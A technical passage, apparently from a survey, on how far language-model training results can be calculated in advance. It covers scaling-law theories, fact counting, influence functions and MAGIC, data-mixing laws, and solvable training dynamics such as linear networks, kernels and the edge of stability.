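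Superposition explains the scaling exponent for model size. A language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many more concepts, in vectors of a few thousand numbers, so it gives each feature its own direction and lets the directions overlap. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied this effect in a small network that compresses a list of features into m numbers and then reconstructs the list.

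If the features can't share dimensions, a network with m dimensions keeps the m most frequent features and loses the rest. If the i-th most frequent feature occurs with frequency i^−a, where a > 1, the loss falls as m^−(a−1), so the exponent depends on the data. The exponent also depends on frequencies under the quantization hypothesis, in which models learn separate skills in order of frequency.

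If the features do overlap, the network represents nearly all of them, with slight interference between them. When many vectors share m dimensions, their squared overlaps average about 1/m. This part of the loss therefore falls as 1/m, so doubling the width halves it. The feature frequencies hardly affect this unless they are very uneven (a above about 1.5). In four families of open models, the fitted exponent for width was 0.91 ± 0.04, and a was about 1 for token frequencies.

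That is a good match, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the match doesn't identify what causes the loss throughout a network. Another theory, from Enoch and Dohmatob's *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026), gives the text a larger role. It provides a formula for how the loss depends on width in a much simpler model that predicts each token only from the one before. The formula uses the unevenness of token frequencies as one of its inputs, and its predictions closely matched experiments on two collections of text.

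Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine the MIT results in one formula, with D tokens, width m and ℓ layers:

L = c₁/D^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀

In Liu and Gore's view, the exponents are the same for all current language models, and the text mainly affects the coefficients and the floor. The two published fits to Hoffmann's runs gave data exponents of 0.28 and 0.37, on either side of 1/3. If Liu and Gore are right, a forecaster doesn't have to calculate the exponents. The hard part is then calculating the coefficients from the text, which neither they nor Cagnetta's group can do yet.

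Liu and Gore suggest that both theories could be correct at different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are still fairly flat and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the predictions become peaked and the exponent settles at 1/3.

### The dimension of the data

An older explanation uses geometry. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020), Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed that a network maps its inputs onto a surface with d dimensions and divides that surface into small regions. It makes roughly the same prediction throughout each region, so smaller regions mean a lower loss. Halving the width of every region takes 2^d times as many weights, just as covering a floor with square tiles half as wide takes four times as many tiles. The size exponent is therefore proportional to 1/d. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), by Yasaman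 Bahri and colleagues, extends the argument to the data exponent.

Published values of the dimension d vary too much to give a useful forecast. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) takes the exponent to be 2/d and infers from Hoffmann's fit that d is about 5.7. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) measured dimensions between 5 and 38 inside trained models, which would give exponents from 0.4 down to 0.05 under the same formula. Measuring d this way also requires a trained network. Barkeshli's random walks produce power laws too, even though they consist of separate tokens with no obvious smooth surface underneath.

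### An experiment that would separate the accounts

The predictions differ most clearly when only the text changes. Cagnetta's formula predicts that the data exponent changes with γ and β, while Liu and Gore predict that it stays at 1/3 late in training. The measured exponents for TinyStories and WikiText did differ over most of the range, but the fits left out the floor, so the difference doesn't show which prediction is right. Even if two texts had the same true exponent, different floors would give the fitted lines different slopes.

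A better test would cut the documents in one collection into pieces of 32 tokens and shuffle all the pieces together. This would leave word frequencies and most short phrases intact but remove nearly every dependency longer than 32 tokens. If loss falls because the horizon grows, the loss curves for the original and shuffled text should fall together at first and then separate once the horizon reaches the length of a piece. If softmax determines how fast loss falls, the shuffled text should have a higher floor, but the excess above it should still fall with an exponent of 1/3. The fits to both curves would have to include the floor.

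Repeating the same text would test a different part of the disagreement. Cagnetta's group limited the amount of text and gave its models enough size and compute to make the most of it. In the MIT group's theory, more data helps mainly because it allows more training steps, so Liu and Gore expect extra passes over a large and varied text to keep lowering the loss. If sampling noise sets the horizon, however, extra passes wouldn't move it, because rereading a text doesn't make its word counts more accurate.

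For model size, the experimenter could change how uneven the token frequencies are and train networks of several widths on each version of the text. Under strong superposition, the width exponent should stay near 1, and the measured overlaps between features should predict how much the loss changes. If the exponent instead changes with the token frequencies, forecasters would have to measure those frequencies in every new collection of text.

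## Can the effect of particular training data be calculated in advance?

Counting how often a simple fact occurs in the training text gives a rough forecast of whether a model will know it. For other abilities, the most accurate methods start from a finished training run and estimate how the result would have changed with slightly different data.

### Counting facts in the corpus

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling*, predicted how well models answer questions from memory, a task called closed-book question answering. They wrote each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Nvidia, headquarters and Santa Clara, and counted the paragraphs of pretraining text that contain the subject, the object, or both. Counting took 600 processors about a week for one corpus of 2.3 billion paragraphs, whereas training their largest model took 112 GPUs about four months.

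The obvious predictor is the share of paragraphs that contain both names. But it ignores how common each name is. Apple turns up in so many contexts that the name is only weakly tied to Cupertino, so a model may find Apple's headquarters harder to learn than Nvidia's. Jiang and colleagues therefore compare the shared paragraphs with the number expected by chance:

I = P(s, o) × log [P(s, o) / (P(s) × P(o))]

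MI = log₂ I

P(s), P(o) and P(s, o) are the shares of paragraphs containing the subject, the object and both. They rescale MI from its range of −30 to 0 onto a scale from 0 to 1, and bring in the model's size Φ, in billions of weights, through an exponent:

SMI = (rescaled MI)^(1 + 1/Φ)

Suppose two companies each appear with their home city in one paragraph in a million, and each city appears in one in 10,000. One company appears in one paragraph in 1,000 and the other in one in 100,000. With both logarithms to base 2, the rescaled MI is 0.39 for the common name and 0.45 for the rare one. For a model with 1 billion weights, the SMI values are 0.15 and 0.20. With 7 billion weights they rise to 0.34 and 0.40, and with unlimited size they would approach the rescaled MI.

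The researchers measured what models know by asking about each fact in 20 wordings. Across 24 models with 14 million to 176 billion weights, SMI predicted accuracy better than the count of shared paragraphs did. For the models above 1 billion weights, a linear fit on SMI explained more than 75 percent of the variation in accuracy. Accuracy levelled off at around 80 percent even in the largest models of each family.

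In an early version of the study, which covered four models, Jiang and colleagues grouped facts with similar scores and fitted the line to each group's average accuracy. This hides much of the scatter and makes the fit sound more precise than it is. For individual facts, the mean squared error was just under 0.06, or a typical error of about 24 percentage points. They also fitted the line to models that already existed, so a forecast for a new model would have to use the slope and intercept from earlier ones.

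A model's size matters partly because it limits how much factual knowledge the model can store. *Physics of Language Models* estimates from controlled datasets that a model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, OLMo 2 7B could store about 14 billion bits, or 1.7 gigabytes. Jiang and colleagues note that reaching this capacity requires about 1,000 exposures to each fact.

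*NanoKnow* (2026) gives independent evidence that the corpus matters. It tested nanochat, a family of small open models, and found that models of every size answered questions more accurately when the answers appeared in their pretraining text. This held even when the prompt included a relevant passage, so part of the advantage may come from familiarity with the subject rather than memory of the answer.

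Counting works less well for skills. The ability to debug a program has no pair of names to count, and a model can add two numbers whose sum appears nowhere in its training text. Jiang and colleagues do cite earlier work that linked word frequencies to performance on numerical reasoning, but a skill draws on many documents, and their effects don't simply add up. Guu and colleagues point out that a model learns less from two similar examples together than the sum of what it would learn from each alone, and that it can learn some things only from a combination of examples. Training on a narrow set of examples can even change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects.

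### Influence functions

Data attribution estimates how a model's behaviour would change if particular training examples were added or removed, without requiring anyone to decide what to count. The gold standard, according to *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), is to remove an example and train again. Doing this for every sequence in OLMo 2 7B's training text would take about 950 million training runs.

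Influence functions replace the retraining with a derivative. Give each training example a multiplier mᵢ on its loss, so that 1 means ordinary training and 0 means leaving the example out. Let f(m) be whatever somebody wants to predict, such as the trained model's loss on one test question. Near ordinary training, f is roughly a straight line in each multiplier:

f(m) ≈ f(1, …, 1) + Σ (mᵢ − 1) × ∂f/∂mᵢ

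The derivative ∂f/∂mᵢ is the influence of example i. Removing the example changes mᵢ by −1, so the estimate subtracts its influence.

The mean of a few numbers is a good toy model of training. The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is 4, and without the 10 it is 2.5. If the 10 has weight m and the other numbers have weight 1, the mean is (10 + 10m)/(4 + m), and its slope at m = 1 is 1.2. The influence estimate for removing the 10 is 4 − 1.2 = 2.8. This is 0.3 too high because the slope grows as m falls, reaching 1.875 at m = 0.

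The error shrinks when the removed data is a smaller part of the whole. With 1,000 numbers, the estimated effect of removing one is 0.1 percent too small. The estimated effect of removing a fifth of the numbers is 20 percent too small, however many there are in total.

Frank Hampel developed influence functions for statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. Guu and colleagues give the formula for the influence of a training example zᵢ on a test example z:

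influence = ∇L(zᵢ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The two ∇L terms are the gradients of the loss on each example, computed at the end of training. H is the Hessian, a matrix of how quickly each entry of the training loss's gradient changes as each weight changes.

In the toy case, the mean is the θ that minimizes the sum of ½(θ − x)² over the data, and each x contributes a gradient of θ − x. At θ = 4 the gradients are 3, 2, 1, 0 and −6, which sum to zero. Removing the 10 leaves a total of 6, so θ has to fall until the total is zero again. The formula divides this 6 by the Hessian, which is 5 because each number adds 1 to it, and predicts a fall of 1.2. The correct fall is 6/4 = 1.5, because only four numbers remain. In a network, the last gradient in the formula converts the shift in the weights into a change in the test loss.

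The Hessian of OLMo 2 7B would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers use approximations. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), some simplify the Hessian, some compress the gradients and others follow the path that the weights took during training. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but pretraining usually stops well before that.

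The results for language models have been disappointing. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers changed the data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* reports that BM25, a standard search method that matches words, found the relevant training documents better than gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and worse on others. If a word search does as well, a method's success at finding relevant documents is weak evidence that it correctly estimates the effect of training on them.

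Many tests also had no way to check whether the influence scores were right. Suppose a model answers a legal question written in French, and the documents with the highest scores are French. The model may have learned the law from them, or only the language. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations on pretraining data didn't verify that high-scoring examples had the property in question. Its own method is to train one model with a set of documents that have a chosen property and another model without them, which confirms that the behaviour came from those documents before anyone scores them.

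### Datamodels

A datamodel estimates the effects of training examples from many training runs instead of a derivative. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022. In its usual form, it is a linear function of which examples are included:

predicted result = b + Σ aᵢmᵢ, where mᵢ is 1 if example i is included and 0 if not

Researchers train models on many different subsets of the data, measure the result each time, and find the constants by regression. In the toy case, the full set and the five sets with one number missing are enough to determine all six constants. The datamodel then predicts the exact mean when the 10 is removed, because that set was used to fit the constants. When both the 1 and the 10 are removed, it predicts 3.25, while the true mean of 2, 3 and 4 is 3.

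Even a perfectly fitted linear datamodel misses interactions between training examples. Fitting one also requires at least as many training runs as there are examples, because the regression has one constant for each example, unless the researchers can make a further assumption, such as that most of the constants are zero.

### Differentiating through the whole run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) returns to influence functions but calculates the derivative exactly, by following each example's effect through every step of training.

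In the toy case, suppose that θ starts at 0 and training stops after two steps with a learning rate of 0.05. With all five numbers, θ moves from 0 to 1 and then to 1.75. Without the 10, it moves to 0.5 and then to 0.9. The Hessian formula, which assumes that training has finished, predicts 0.10 for the second run. Differentiating through both steps gives a much better answer:

- The second step added 0.05 × (10 − 1) = 0.45 to θ because of the 10.
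- The first step added 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, but the second step shrinks any earlier difference by a quarter, which leaves 0.375.
- The total influence is 0.825, so the prediction is 1.75 − 0.825 = 0.925.

MAGIC does the same for a network by working backwards through training. It first computes how the test loss depends on the final weights. Then, for each step from last to first, it reloads the weights and the batch, calculates how much the examples in that batch contributed, and computes how the test loss depends on the weights before that step. A single backward pass gives the influence of every training example on that test loss.

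Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random 1 percent subsets of the training data, retraining, and comparing the predicted losses with the actual ones. For a small image classifier, the rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma 2B, a Google language model that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97 for losses on test questions, while existing methods did no better than random guessing. MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the losses almost exactly. Its predictions became less accurate when they removed more data, up to 20 percent, because, as in the toy case, the derivative describes only small changes.

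These results show that the approximations caused much of the earlier trouble, since the straight-line estimate works very well when its slope is right. However, the results hold only under certain conditions.

MAGIC fixes the seed and the order of the data, so it predicts how one particular run would have turned out. Predicting the average over new seeds would require repeating the calculation for several runs. Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the multipliers has only a small effect on the derivative. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, and Ilyas and Engstrom say that finding a smooth variant can take work. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the method can't account for the data used in those steps.

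The calculation takes about as much computation as three to five training runs for each quantity predicted. For OLMo 2 7B, that would be 5 to 8 × 10²³ operations. One calculation could cover all of MMLU if the quantity were the average loss over the exam, but tracing each of its 14,042 questions separately would take 14,042 calculations. Ilyas and Engstrom's tests on language models all involved fine-tuning, and pretraining would be a much larger undertaking.

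### Simulating a run from its list of examples

An earlier method, the simulator that Guu and colleagues built in 2023, predicts whole loss curves. At each step it updates the loss on a test example by a simple rule:

L_t = α(c_t) × L_(t−1) + β(c_t)

Here c_t is the batch at step t. Each training example has two learned constants, one that multiplies the loss and one that adds to it, and α and β are their sums over the batch.

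The multiplication lets the simulator represent redundancy. If two examples each halve the loss, the first takes it from 100 to 50 and the second from 50 to 25, so whichever comes second reduces it by less. Influence functions instead divide the credit equally between redundant examples, so, as Guu and colleagues note, 100 documents that all teach the same essential thing could each rank below one document that teaches something trivial.

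They fitted the simulator to 20 fine-tuning runs per task and tested it on 10 others. In the best cases, where they trained only a small part of a model with 3 billion weights, the rank correlation between predicted and actual final losses was 0.89 on each of two tasks. An older method that uses gradients from ten checkpoints scored 0.45 and 0.04 on the same tasks. When they trained all the weights, the simulator's correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.81.

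Each run for those two tasks used 64 examples from the same pool of 100, so nearly every example had already appeared in the runs used to fit the simulator. The simulator has no constants for new examples. GPTfluence, a successor described in *On Training Data Influence of GPT Models* (2024), estimates an example's effect from its text, using a separate language model that turns the text into numbers. This lets it simulate training on new examples, but it still has to be fitted to completed runs.

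### Choosing between collections of text

Developers rarely decide on single documents. More often they choose how much of each source to include, and data-mixing laws predict the effect of that choice. Jiasheng Ye and colleagues proposed an exponential law:

Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ × exp(Σ tᵢⱼrⱼ)

Lᵢ is the loss on text of type i, and rⱼ is the share of the training text that comes from source j. The constant tᵢⱼ measures how much source j helps with text of type i. If tᵢⱼ is −3 for the effect of code on code and zero for the effect of every other source on code, raising the share of code from 10 to 20 percent multiplies the reducible part of the loss on code by e^−0.3, or about 0.74.

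After fitting the constants to proxy runs, the developer searches for the mixture with the lowest average predicted loss. Training the proxies can take a lot of compute. According to *Chameleon* (2025), Ye's group's method uses 20 mixtures and four sizes of proxy model.

The best data mixture for small models may not be the best for large ones. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, explains that the popular RegMix method relies on mixtures ranking largely the same as models grow. MixMin and a related method train one model on each source, rather than on mixtures, and combine the models' predictions to approximate a model trained on the mixture. This approximation is accurate only under idealized conditions. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) includes model size in its mixture law. Its mixtures gave higher benchmark scores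 than those of other methods on models with up to 55 billion weights, of which 1.2 billion are active for each token.

It is hard to tell which law is best, because each new paper tends to report that its own method wins. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) found that its own regression chose better mixtures than four earlier laws in all of its settings. *Chameleon* beat the mixture of Ye's group on web text and books but did worse on scientific papers and code, and Ye's group had tuned that mixture for a different collection. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) offers a reason for the inconsistent results, showing that the existing methods all assume some relation between mixture and loss but estimate its constants inaccurately. Its alternative re-estimates the constants and adjusts the mixture throughout the run, so it no longer fixes the data in advance.

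A fair test of any such forecast requires training the large model on the rejected options too. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, did this for 25 collections of text. They trained 1,050 models, using three seeds for each collection at each of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, with 100 tokens per weight. They then measured how often the small models' results correctly predicted which of two collections would give the largest models the higher average score on ten benchmarks.

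The 25 collections of training data form 300 possible pairs. Comparing models with 150 million weights identified the better collection in about 80 percent of these pairs, while guessing would be right half the time. Each of these models took roughly 2 percent as much compute to train as one of the largest.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to results from several model sizes, and none led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the collections at one size. Scaling laws can in principle predict that one collection will overtake another as models grow, but errors in the fitted curves seem to cancel that advantage.

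The accuracy of these predictions depended heavily on the benchmark. For the easier of the two sets of school science questions, even tiny models ranked the collections well. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that other forecasters also found hard, the only predictions better than chance came from partly trained versions of the largest models. Rankings are easier to predict when different collections lead to clearly different scores and repeated runs on the same collection lead to similar ones. At the largest size, changing only the random seed could shift a score by about 2 points, so which of two collections of similar quality scores higher is partly luck.

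Small models were much more informative when measured by the probability they gave to the correct answer instead of by accuracy. On MMLU, HellaSwag and two programming tests, choices between training texts based on this measure were correct more than 80 percent of the time, using 0.01 percent of the compute of the largest models. The small models could solve hardly any of the programming problems, but the probabilities they gave to correct programs still showed which training text was better. The measure did not help on two mathematics tests, where choices stayed close to chance.

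These forecasts only rank the collections of training data, which is enough for choosing between them. However, the largest models have only a seventh as many weights as OLMo 2 7B.

### Why attribution can't start from nothing

Mixing laws and small-scale comparisons predict new runs, but they need proxy runs. Influence functions and MAGIC need a finished run of the model itself. They start from f(1, …, 1), the measured result of ordinary training, and estimate how small changes to the data would alter it.

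The corrections become meaningless when the dataset changes too much. In the toy case, the influences of the five numbers add up to zero, so the estimated mean after removing all five is still 4, even though there are no numbers left to average.

Some interesting questions concern small changes to the training data. Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up about 0.1 percent of OLMo 2 7B's training text, and code about 2 percent. Ilyas and Engstrom's results may not apply to removing either one, because they removed random examples, which leaves plenty of similar ones behind. Removing all the code would leave almost nothing that could teach the same skills. Guu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that influence functions systematically underestimate the effect of removing groups of examples.

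The effect of changing a model's architecture or size is even harder to predict, because the change alters the function f itself, and the derivatives from one training run don't describe another network's f. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that even when the same model is trained further, the examples with the most influence so far need not be the best ones to show it next. For instance, once a model has learned to add, it gains little from the pages it learned addition from.

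## In which systems can the whole course of training be calculated?

Data attribution has to start from a finished run because nobody has a formula for f, the function that turns a specification into a result. Some simplified systems do have such a formula, or at least an equation that describes every stage of training. *Neural networks* (2023) describes the gold standard as an exact solution for networks of any depth and data of any structure. The known solutions are much less general. Each restricts the network, the data or the optimizer, and some take more computation than training does.

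### Linear networks

A linear network multiplies its input by one layer of weights after another, with nothing nonlinear in between. With two layers, the output is y = W₂W₁x. The product W₂W₁ is a single matrix, so the network can't compute anything that one layer couldn't. Its training is still complicated because the gradient for each layer depends on the other layer's weights.

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out how such a network learns. Suppose it has to learn the properties of living things, for instance that canaries fly and oaks have roots. If the inputs are uncorrelated with one another, all that matters about the data is the table of correlations between inputs and outputs. A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, splits this table into independent patterns, each with a strength s. A strong pattern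 might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

For a single pattern, let p be the weight from the input to the hidden layer and q the weight from there to the output. The network then reproduces the pattern with strength a = pq, and training reduces the error ½(s − pq)². With a small learning rate, the weights change smoothly:

τ dp/dt = q(s − pq)

τ dq/dt = p(s − pq)

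Here τ is the inverse of the learning rate. By the product rule, τ da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a). The difference p² − q² never changes, so if both weights start out tiny they stay almost equal, and p² + q² is about 2a. This leaves one equation for the strength of the pattern:

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

When a is close to zero, so is its rate of growth. The pattern therefore seems to make no progress for a while, then grows quickly, and finally levels off at s. Starting from a₀, it is half learned after a time of

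t½ = (τ/2s) × ln(s/a₀ − 1)

With τ = 1, the formula gives the following times:

| Initial strength a₀ | Pattern of strength 4 | Pattern of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.04 | 3.45 |
| 0.000001 | 1.90 | 6.91 |

In the first row, the weak pattern has reached only 0.8 percent of its strength when the strong one is half learned. The correlations in the data and the size of the initial weights determine the order and timing of learning, so both can be calculated without training the network. The solution also gives the outcome of training. A network with 10 hidden neurons learns only the 10 strongest patterns.

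The exact solution also assumes that all inputs vary equally, that the initial weights already line up with the patterns, and that the loss is the squared error. The assumption about initial weights mattered little when Saxe and colleagues trained networks from small random weights on 32 items with 1,000 properties each, generated from a branching tree. The formula approximated the learning curves well, although learning came somewhat later than predicted because the patterns competed at first. The formula also worked for a network with a nonlinear hidden layer, but Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the task.

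Natural text violates the assumptions about inputs because some tokens are far more common than others. Language models also use a different loss. Linearity is a bigger problem because a linear network adds up separate contributions from its input tokens, so "bank" contributes the same amount whether the word before it is "river" or "savings". If the network had to predict the next token from the current one alone, it could learn at most a table of which token tends to follow which. The order of learning may carry over better than the timing. Simon and colleagues cite several studies in which ordinary nonlinear networks also learned simple functions before complex ones.

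### Infinitely wide networks

Networks can become easier to analyse as they get wider, because a theory can describe the neurons as a population without tracking each one. The initial weights must be smaller in wider networks, or the sums inside the network would grow without limit as neurons are added. Simon and colleagues explain that two theories result, depending on how fast the last layer's initial weights shrink with width.

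If they shrink as 1/√n for n neurons, each weight barely moves during training, but the tiny movements add up to a large change in the output. Because the weights stay close to their initial values θ₀, a straight-line approximation is accurate throughout:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradients ∇f(x; θ₀) act as a fixed list of features, and training only decides how much weight to give each one. A function known as the neural tangent kernel compares two inputs:

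K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The kernel K(x, x′) measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output for x. With squared error and small steps, the errors e on the training examples follow de/dt = −Ke. The eigenvectors of K again give separate patterns, and the error on a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt). It halves after 0.17 units of time if λ is 4, and after 0.69 if λ is 1. Patterns with larger eigenvalues are still learned first, but there is no initial plateau as in a two-layer linear network.

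A theorist can also predict the test error from the eigenvalues of the kernel K over the data and how much of the target function lies along each eigenvector. Simon and colleagues report that such calculations accurately predict how well these networks do on new examples.

A language model's kernel would be too large to write down. For the 3.9 trillion tokens of OLMo 2 7B's training text, it would have at least 1.5 × 10²⁵ entries, almost 100 times the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. A forecaster could estimate the eigenvalues from a sample instead, but the theory would still assume that the hidden layers stay as they were at the start, because that is what happens in the kernel limit. No new mechanism can form inside such layers. A real network's hidden layers do change during training, so the theory overestimates how many examples it needs.

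In the other theory, the last layer's weights shrink as 1/n. The output starts so small that the other weights have to change a lot to compensate, and the network learns new features. Hyperparameter transfer with μP relies on the same scaling.

Simon and colleagues reproduce a small experiment that shows both kinds of training in one network. A "student" network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate a "teacher" with three, and the runs differ only in a number that multiplies the student's output. With a multiplier of 30, the student's weights hardly move even though the loss falls. With a multiplier of 0.1, the weights grow and gather around the directions of the teacher's three neurons.

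In this second limit, the equations describe how the distribution of all the neurons' weights changes during training. They are easy to solve when the data are simple enough. For example, if the inputs are random and the right answer depends on only a few directions in them, a few summary numbers can describe the whole process. But each neuron in a language model has thousands of incoming weights, so the distribution lies in a space of thousands of dimensions. The obvious way to solve the equations is then to take a large sample of neurons and move each along its gradient, computed on the training text, but this saves no computation because it amounts to training a wide network.

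Transformers raise a further difficulty because they can grow in width, number of layers, number of attention heads and context length, and the result can depend on how these quantities are taken to infinity. Simon and colleagues describe two infinite-depth limits, one dividing each layer's contribution by the depth and the other by the square root of the depth. Transformers in the two limits arrive at qualitatively different solutions, and it isn't yet clear which limit matters more.

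### Straight-line approximations of a real language model

A real transformer's weights move far from their initial values during training, but they might stay close to a recent checkpoint for a while. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested this on a model with 150 million weights, trained on 3 billion tokens of web text. They saved a checkpoint after every tenth of the run. From each one, they trained a linear approximation of the network for another tenth, then put the resulting weights into the real network and measured its loss. They also tried a cruder version that also approximates the loss as a quadratic function of the weights.

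For a batch size of 64 sequences, the table shows the share of the whole run over which each approximation predicted the fall in loss to within 10 percent. The largest possible share is 10 percent.

| Starting checkpoint | Straight-line network | Quadratic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of training | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| 70% | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| 90% | 10.0% | 8.4% |

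Early in training, when the loss falls fastest, the approximation fails almost immediately, but towards the end it holds for as long as it was tested. A solvable theory may therefore describe the last part of pretraining quite well, but it would have to start from a checkpoint that only the real run can produce.

Calculating the course of training this way would also take a lot of computation. Meterez and colleagues trained their approximations on as many tokens as the stretch of the run they replaced. With a quadratic loss, the weights evolve independently along each direction of curvature, so in principle a formula can give their position at any later step without calculating the steps in between. But finding those directions is itself a large calculation. To estimate the curvatures at a single checkpoint of their small model, Meterez and colleagues had to hold 750 gigabytes in memory,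 spread over 16 processors.

### The edge of stability

Curvature also limits how large a training step can be. Suppose that the loss along one direction is ½Sx², where x is the distance from the minimum and S is the curvature. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

new x = (1 − ηS) × old x

With a learning rate η of 0.01 and a curvature S of 190, each step multiplies x by −0.9, so the weight jumps back and forth across the minimum but gets closer. With a curvature of 210, each step multiplies x by −1.1, and after 50 steps the jumps are 117 times as large. The jumps grow whenever S is greater than 2/η, which is 200 here.

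*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens when a network reaches this boundary. The largest curvature, called the sharpness, tends to rise during training, for reasons that remain unexplained. In one image model it reached 2/η after about 2,900 steps. The weights then swung more and more widely, and the loss rose. But the sharpness suddenly dropped below the boundary, the swings died down, and the cycle began again. This regime is called the edge of stability.

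The explanation comes from expanding the gradient one term further than usual. If the weights are a distance x from their average position w, along the direction u of greatest curvature, the gradient is approximately

∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w)

The second term causes the swings. It changes sign with x, so it averages to zero over many steps. The third term contains x², which is positive whether x is positive or negative, so it doesn't cancel. It pushes the weights towards regions of lower sharpness, and larger swings make it push harder.

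A central flow keeps the lasting effect of the swings and leaves out the swings themselves. When only one direction is unstable, the equation is

dw/dt = −η × [∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

Here σ² is the average of x². Cohen and colleagues calculate the one value of σ² that keeps the sharpness from rising above 2/η, rather than measuring it. They also derive a version for any number of unstable directions, and another for RMSProp, the Adam optimizer without momentum.

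In tests against real training on six architectures, including a transformer and Mamba, the flow generally stayed close to the optimizer's weights and predicted the smoothed loss curve. A simpler equation without the sharpness term drifted away once the network reached the edge of stability. The flow was less accurate at high learning rates, in networks whose activation functions have sharp corners, and with the cross-entropy loss that language models use. The tests used only small tasks, which were sorting short sequences and classifying part of a standard image dataset.

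Unlike the theories of linear and very wide networks, a central flow requires no assumptions about the data. But following the flow requires computing the gradient of the actual loss at every point along the path, and repeatedly recomputing the directions of greatest curvature and how those curvatures change. This takes much more computation than training, so Cohen and colleagues could do it only for small networks. They present the flow as a tool for understanding optimizers.

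*Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) needs less computation than the central flow and uses one equation each for the centre of the swings, their direction and their size. It also reproduces how the sharpness first overshoots the boundary, which the central flow smooths away. But even in its coarsest form, it takes about three times as much computation as the gradient descent it approximates. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) applies a related approach to Adam.

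For language models, the randomness of training batches is an obstacle in addition to the computation required. Both the central flow and Edge Flow describe training in which every step uses all of the data. OLMo 2 7B went through its text about once, so a single such step would take as much computation as its whole main stage of training. Real runs use random batches instead, which changes the dynamics. Meterez and colleagues restarted quadratic approximations of their language model with learning rates and batch sizes between a quarter and four times the original, and recorded which ones diverged. They concluded that most language-model training takes place at an edge of stability. With small and medium batches, however, the noise sets the limit, and shrinking the batch can by itself cause divergence. Cohen and colleagues say it is unclear whether any smooth path describes training with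 random batches.

Even a perfectly accurate flow would predict only weights and losses. Because the theory treats the loss as a black box, it can predict that a high learning rate leads to regions where the loss is less sharply curved, but not what a model in such a region can do.

### Predicting behaviour without the weights

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, skip the weights and predict a model's answers. They studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Their transformers were tiny, with one attention head per layer, and learned one of three artificial tasks:

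- Balls and urns: predict the next ball drawn from an urn that contains several kinds of ball in unknown proportions.
- Linear regression: work out a hidden linear rule from pairs of inputs and outputs, and apply it to a new input.
- Classification: give the label of an item that appeared earlier in the prompt in a slightly different form.

In the first task, the experimenters create D urns in advance, and every training sequence comes from one of them. Two strategies predict the next ball well. A memorizing predictor has all D urns stored and calculates which of them probably produced the balls so far. A generalizing predictor uses only the counts of each color. If 4 of the first 10 balls are red and there are 8 possible colors, it puts the chance that the next ball is red at (4 + 1)/(10 + 8), or 28 percent. Memorizing gives better predictions on the training urns, but it requires storing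 them all and doesn't carry over to new urns.

Trained transformers behave like one predictor or the other, or a mixture of both. With few urns they memorize, and with many they generalize. In between, they often generalize at first and switch to memorizing if training continues. Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a Bayesian choice between the two strategies, in which a better fit to the data counts in favour of a strategy and complexity counts against it:

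answer = g × (memorizing answer) + (1 − g) × (generalizing answer)

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is than the generalizing predictor's on the training sequences. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, each measured as the size of the smallest compressed file that holds the predictor's code and stored data. More urns make K_M larger. At the start of training, the complexity term dominates, which favours generalizing. The first term grows with N and can eventually outweigh the complexity term.

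Both losses and both complexities can be computed without a neural network, but Wurgaft and colleagues had to fit the three constants α, β and γ to the outputs of trained transformers. For each setting, they used 11 training runs with between 4 and 4,096 urns or their equivalent. They fitted the constants on 80 percent of the combinations of D and N and kept the rest for testing.

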